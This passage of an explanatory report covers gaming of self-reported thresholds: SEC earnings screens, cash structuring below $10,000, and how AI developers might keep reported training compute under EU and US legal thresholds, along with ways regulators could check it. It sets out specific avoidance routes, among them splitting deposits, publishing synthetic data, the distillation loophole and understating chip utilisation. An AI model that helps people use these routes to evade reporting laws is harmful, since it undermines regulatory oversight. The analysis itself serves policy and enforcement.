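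The SEC could therefore use the screen only to decide where to look. To bring a case, its investigators needed to find accounting entries that nobody could justify. The SEC announced the first two settlements in September 2020. Interface, which makes carpet tiles, paid 5 million dollars over unsupported adjustments that had raised its profits in several quarters of 2015 and 2016. Fulton Financial, a bank, paid 1.5 million dollars. It had kept an allowance for losses too long, and reversing it in mid-2017 added a cent per share in a quarter when the bank would otherwise have missed forecasts. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. In 2022 the pest-control company Rollins paid 8 million dollars over similar adjustments.

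These cases show that the screen can uncover real violations, but not how often it does, because the announcements don't include the number of companies that the SEC examined and cleared.

### Cash deposits under 10,000 dollars

American banks must report to the government any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Someone with $18,000 in cash can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday. Both deposit slips are accurate, but federal law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split up cash transactions to prevent the report. The money can be legal, and the depositor may owe no tax on it.

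In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors then had to show only that the defendant had split the money to avoid the report.

This makes the bunching itself very close to the offence. An investigator who sees a series of deposits between 9,000 and 10,000 dollars doesn't need to find an underlying crime, and under civil forfeiture law the government could seize the account without charging the owner. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took more than 35,000 dollars from the Dehko family, who owned a supermarket in Michigan. But the family made frequent deposits because their insurance covered the loss of cash only up to 10,000 dollars. The government eventually returned the money.

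In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, published *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, a review of a sample of structuring seizures from 2012 to 2014. In about nine out of ten cases, the evidence indicated that the owners had earned the money lawfully. The reporting rule is meant to expose drug dealers, money launderers and tax evaders, but the seizures mostly affected small businesses.

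By coincidence, this is about the same proportion of innocent people as in the hypothetical band of 1,000 reports. But these owners lost their working capital first and then had to argue for its return, while an honest plant manager in that band would lose a day or two to an inspector and keep her permit.

The IRS announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 wrote a similar limit into law, allowing the IRS to seize structured money only if it comes from an illegal source or if the owner split it up to conceal another crime. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is still illegal.

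### Width, secrecy and penalties

A narrow band gives the highest success rate. If all 300 extra reports in the opening example lay in the top part of the band, where the regulator expected only 100, that part would contain 102 false reports out of 400, and about a quarter of the audits there would succeed. But a narrow band is the easiest for owners to avoid by reporting a lower figure. The right width depends on how quickly the risk of exposure by other evidence grows as a lie gets bigger. Where a supplier's fuel bills would expose a lie of 5 tons, a band of 5 tons is enough. For solvent fumes, which owners mostly estimate themselves, there may be no other evidence to expose even a very large lie, and the regulator then has to audit reports at every level below the threshold.

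Keeping the band secret lets a regulator use a narrower one, but the secret won't last, because consultants who prepare reports for many plants will notice which clients get inspected. An audit that nobody expects also can't deter anyone, although it can still catch false reports. A reasonable compromise is to announce that some reports below the line will be audited but keep the exact selection private. The IRS does something like this with tax returns, scoring them with a secret formula and using random audits to keep the formula up to date.

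Higher fines reduce the number of audits needed. If the fine for the invented plants doubles to 480,000 dollars, an 11 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter a lie. The sliding rule then needs a band of only about 5.6 tons and three audits a year instead of ten. But a fine this large would ruin a manager who made an honest mistake, and many plants seem to have made such mistakes in reporting toxic chemicals. It makes more sense to correct ordinary errors, collect whatever is owed, and keep the heavy fine for cases with altered records or other signs of intent.

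Those who lawfully change their behaviour to stay below a threshold need a different kind of follow-up. A manager who really cut her emissions to 97 tons did what the rule was meant to achieve. If she then faces frequent inspections, she may decide that the cut wasn't worth it, or lower her reported figure further just to leave the audited band, which would make her look as if she were hiding something. Inspectors can reduce this burden by checking fuel bills or meter data first and visiting only if those don't match the report. If an audit finds that a plant stays below the threshold by sending work to a sister plant, the regulator should change the counting rule rather than fine the owner.

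## Self-reported training compute for AI models

An AI developer can be in much the same position as the manager of the hypothetical plant, except that the legal threshold applies to computation instead of pollution. Training a model means running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need the strictest rules because models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts.

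### The laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and could therefore pose "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, limit its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

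California and New York use a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under California's law, developers determine for themselves whether a model exceeds the threshold, and they don't have to report a compute figure to the state.

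Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to track the model's compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the total will exceed that threshold. It may use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

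A developer whose model stays below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations does not notify the Commission. It normally has to record the model's training compute and show the Commission the record on request, but developers of free, open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this too. The Commission therefore receives no routine reports on models just below the threshold, just as the EPA receives none from facilities just below the reporting thresholds for its toxics inventory.

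The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for this had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The threshold is somewhat less rigid than the 100-ton limit. A developer above 10²⁵ can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can apply the strict rules to a model below 10²⁵ if it judges the model equally capable or influential. A developer therefore can't be sure of escaping the rules by getting below the threshold.

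### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

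The developer can check this from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the developer's 10,000 H100s perform 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the run takes about 28 days.

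Now suppose that some of the training text is synthetic. The developer had another model of the same size write 1.25 trillion tokens and kept only the best. At two operations per parameter and token, the writing took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission counts all of that, including the text the developer threw away, unless the data are publicly accessible. The plan now comes to 10.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the line. The developer can get under it in several ways:

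| What the developer does | Compute it uses (10²⁴ FLOP) | Compute that counts | Figure in its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan and reports it | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Trains on only 3.7 trillion tokens | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Publishes the synthetic text | 10.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Keeps the text private and leaves it out of the count | 10.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Training on less data is a real change in behaviour, and the resulting model will probably be slightly less capable. Publishing the synthetic text is avoidance, because the same operations produce the same model. The Commission exempts public synthetic data on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other public data, and the wording of the exemption doesn't exclude data that the developer published itself. Leaving the compute used to generate private synthetic text out of the count is misreporting.

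The 30 percent margin makes this last case hard to prove, since the true figure of 10.6 × 10²⁴ is only about 10 percent above the reported 9.6 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows the margin because developers can't always estimate precisely, so it doesn't excuse a developer that knows about the missing operations. But an inspector would have to show that the developer knew about them, because an honest developer could estimate 9.9 × 10²⁴, use 12.8 × 10²⁴, and still be within the margin.

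### What counts as training

Two studies from 2025 try to settle which operations should count. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised the EU's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They would count operations that directly update the final model's parameters, along with operations that produce training material specific to that model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count nearly everything a developer spends on the way to the finished system, because any narrower rule invites gaming. The Commission's own rules fall between the two:

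| Does it count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data | Yes | Only if the data depend on the model in training | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model | No | No, if the teacher stays fixed | Yes, unless the teacher is free to everyone |
| Training runs that lead nowhere | No | No | Yes |
| Training ten models and joining them into one | Yes, all ten | Only the largest | Yes, all ten |
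| Training meant only to make the model safer | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice of counting method can change the total by much more than the 30 percent margin. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and merges them, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP by the Commission's method and 10²⁵ FLOP by Erben and colleagues' method. Erben and colleagues admit that their method could let developers hide compute, but saw no evidence that this would become common.

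Erben and colleagues would leave ordinary synthetic text out of the compute count because a developer can reuse it for other models, like any data set. The compute used to generate it is also hard to measure. A developer may generate ten or a hundred answers for each one it keeps, and one public data set contains answers from 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute. However, the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

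They make an exception for data that a model generates for its own training, because generating the data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program published in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

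In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student took 9 × 10²⁴, including the compute used to generate its training data with the teacher. Under the Commission's rules, the student is below the threshold. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and would add the teacher's training compute, for a total of 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's draft guidelines also included the teacher's training compute, but the final version does not.

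If a student model's total includes its teacher's training compute, a student small enough to run on a phone would count as a model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, even if it were far weaker than its teacher. A regulator trying to catch the most dangerous models would then have to review many harmless ones.

Casper and colleagues would exempt freely available teacher models and data from the compute count. They note that a developer could exploit this exemption by releasing its own half-finished components, so they suggest still counting anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. A similar exception in the EU guidelines would stop developers from excluding compute by publishing their synthetic text.

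**Reinforcement learning.** After the main run, developers often have a model attempt many problems and adjust it according to how well it did. Each token of these attempts takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates and trains on 1 trillion tokens, that adds 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A total of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the main run would then rise to 12.8 × 10²⁴, well over the threshold.

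The Commission counts all operations that update the model, and its rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the attempts as well, but it doesn't count the training of separate models that grade the attempts. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers needn't track minor activities in detail if these make up less than 20 percent of the total. That would let a developer that used 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP leave out nearly 2.4 × 10²⁴ and arrive at a total just over 9.6 × 10²⁴. This hardly mattered when post-training used little compute. They estimate that one stage of it added about 1 percent to the compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B. But for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, post-training took about 20 percent of the total.

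If a developer continues to train its own model, the Commission adds the new compute to the old. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another independently adds 3.1 × 10²⁴. The resulting model took 12.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so neither company has to notify the Commission. If the second company were working on the first one's behalf, the Commission would count their compute together. Casper and colleagues propose treating formal partners as a single developer to prevent this kind of splitting.

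Europe has no official technical standard for self-reporting training compute. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

### Too few models for a distribution test

A test for a sudden change in the density of models at the threshold needs many models near it. With the formula that Ghanem and Zhang applied to Chinese cities, a halving of the density at the threshold becomes statistically significant only with about 80 models in the range just below and 40 in the range just above. Even with that many models, the test would miss such a drop about half the time.

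Numbers like these don't exist near the top of the field. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected from past trends that developers would release about 61 notable models with known training compute in 2025, across all sizes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It forecast the total number of notable models above that line:

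| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These are forecasts from May 2025, not counts. They treat a base model and its later versions as one model and exclude unannounced models.

The number of models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold is larger but very uncertain. The error ranges in Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 stretched from 25 to 2,007 models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

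The test might work better at 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above this level. But many of their compute figures are outsiders' estimates. If these are often wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 2, they will blur any jump at the threshold, even if it is present in the developers' own figures.

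Even a clear jump wouldn't prove that anyone had lied, because a developer chooses the numbers of parameters and tokens in advance and can set its training compute just below the threshold, like the employer who stops at 49 workers. The compute used for reinforcement learning is a little less predictable, but the developer can track the total during training and stop before reaching the threshold.

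Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a developer that kept its models under 10²⁵ FLOP would quickly fall behind the leaders. Any bunching below the threshold is therefore more likely among smaller companies, which gain less from a slightly bigger model and have fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

A change in the threshold would provide better evidence of the law's effect than a single snapshot. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because they think the current one captures too many older models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. If models cluster below 10²⁵ now and below 10²⁶ after the threshold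 is raised, the law is the likely cause.

There is little public evidence that developers have gamed compute thresholds. Casper et al. and Erben et al. describe many ways to stay under a threshold, but neither names a developer that has used one to avoid a legal duty. The disputed figure that Casper et al. discuss is a cost, the widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That budget left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as one of V3's teachers.

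The example is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI notes, DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two models share most of their compute. If the further training took 20 percent of R1's total compute, R1 used about a quarter more than V3. The $6 million figure may still have been misleading about the cost of the whole project, because it's unclear how much DeepSeek spent on experiments.

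### Second measurements of compute

With so few models, checking each one is more promising than studying their distribution. Erben and colleagues reviewed the possible sources:

| Second source | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own estimate by another method | Large inconsistencies | The developer supplies both figures | Yes |
| A cloud company's records | An upper limit on the size of a run | Unclear legal powers | Technically yes |
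| Electricity use | Roughly how long the chips ran | Says little about utilisation | If the data are detailed enough |
| Test results of the finished model | Models that are too good for their stated compute | Efficient training looks like underreporting | Only as a rough screen |
| Tamper-resistant logs on the chips | The size of a run, directly | Needs new technology and worldwide cooperation | No |

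The easiest check is to ask developers for both calculations in the example, one from parameters and tokens and one from chips and time. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Other work they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, so a developer could still misreport its compute severalfold without failing the check.

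They also acknowledge that this check can't detect fraud. A developer that trained on 4.4 trillion tokens but claims 4 trillion can make both calculations agree just by lowering the stated utilisation from 44 to 40 percent. Similarly, a plant owner's permit and emissions report will agree if she uses the same false hourly rate in both.

Most developers of large models rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies, whose bills for chip time are the closest equivalent to an employer's report of wages. The bill for the example run would show 10,000 chips for 28 days. But utilisation in large training runs is typically 20 to 60 percent, so the bill is consistent with anything from 4.8 to 14.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

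The compute bill is more useful for detecting large understatements than small ones. Suppose the developer used 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, which takes 58 days, but reports 9.6 × 10²⁴. To match the bill, it would have to claim a utilisation of only 19 percent, which is low enough to look suspicious. If it used 10.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reported the same 9.6 × 10²⁴, it would only have to claim 36 percent, which nobody would notice.

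A developer with a suspicious computing bill can say that the chips spent half the time on failed experiments or on serving customers, neither of which counts toward training compute. To check this, an inspector would need records of what the chips were doing. Cloud companies already collect some of this information, and Erben and colleagues think these companies could learn to distinguish large training runs from other work.

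The legal obstacles are greater. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it's unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand a cloud company's records of its customers. In 2023, an American executive order directed cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figure. This confirmation would be weaker evidence if the two were close partners or the same company, just as an employer's report is weaker evidence when the employer and worker have agreed on a false wage.

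Developers of general-purpose models must normally document how much energy they used, and the power company has its own meter readings, which it has no reason to falsify. If each of the 10,000 chips and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 9,400 megawatt-hours. But a data centre usually does several jobs at once, and chips draw power even while waiting for data, so metered electricity is a less reliable guide to the number of operations than a gas bill is to carbon dioxide emissions.

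**Test results.** Models trained with more compute are generally better at predicting text and answering test questions, so an outsider can estimate a model's compute from its scores. A model that does much better than others with the same stated compute deserves a closer look, but there are many innocent explanations. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a maths test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. A distilled model would also look suspicious, even if its developer followed the Commission's rules exactly.

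Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal in which chips would log their activity, inspectors would check samples of the logs, and governments would track where the chips went. This could expose both understated and undeclared training runs. Declared compute totals might jump when the system began, as reported pollution did when China introduced automatic air-quality monitors. Erben and colleagues say the technology isn't available yet and the proposal would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world.

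### Auditing a training run

An inspector with access to the developer can do better than any of these outside checks. She can count the parameters directly in the finished model, which anyone can do if the model is open. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so she also has to find out how many are used. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion per token, putting all 400 billion into the formula overestimates the compute by a factor of ten.

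The number of tokens is harder to check because the finished model doesn't contain a count of them. The inspector has to rely on the developer's logs and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. A developer could falsify these, but it would have to keep the data, dates, chip use and results consistent, and probably keep several engineers quiet. EU law protects employees who report violations of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for these reports.

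If only a few dozen models are near the threshold, the Commission could audit nearly all of them and wouldn't need random samples to find out how common false figures are. It would have to look at models well below 10²⁵ as well as those just under it, because honest estimates can be off by 30 percent and a figure falsified by a factor of two could pass most paper checks. Models below the threshold are hard to find because their developers don't notify anyone.

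Knowing who has large clusters of chips helps regulators check self-reported compute. Few companies can assemble enough chips to train a model above the threshold, and some of them announce it. Meta, for example, said it was buying 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of the biggest clusters, based on public reports, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data. The map would show who *could* have trained a model above the threshold.

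### Is compute easier to verify than emissions?

There are good reasons to think that training compute is easier to verify than a plant's pollution. Weather doesn't affect compute, and a developer plans the amount before training begins. Smoke disperses within hours, but a training run leaves lasting evidence in the model's parameters and the developer's accounts. Large runs need thousands of expensive chips, so the companies that sell, house and power them also hold some of the evidence. A regulator would also have far fewer developers than plants to check.

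Training compute is harder for an inspector to check than pollution. Anyone with the right instrument can measure pollution without permission, as the American embassy in Beijing did with a monitor on its own premises. No one can count a data centre's operations from outside. Its electricity use shows that the chips were running, but not whether they were training this model, testing another or answering customers' questions. An inspector can also return to a chimney to take another reading, but she can't measure a training run again once it is over.

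The definition of training compute is also less settled than that of a ton of sulphur dioxide, which people agree on even if they dispute how to measure it. An inspector with complete and accurate logs can still get totals that differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether she counts the compute used to train a teacher model, to generate synthetic data, or to train all ten models that the developer combined.

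On balance, a huge training run is harder to hide than a plant's emissions, but it's easier to argue about what the run was for. Current methods would probably expose a developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP and reported a tenth of it, but probably not one that used 10.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reported 9.6 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues aren't very worried about errors as small as the second, since a model slightly over the threshold is hardly more capable than one slightly under it. Unclear accounting rules are a bigger problem, because they could let a developer report compute far below the threshold without stating a false number.
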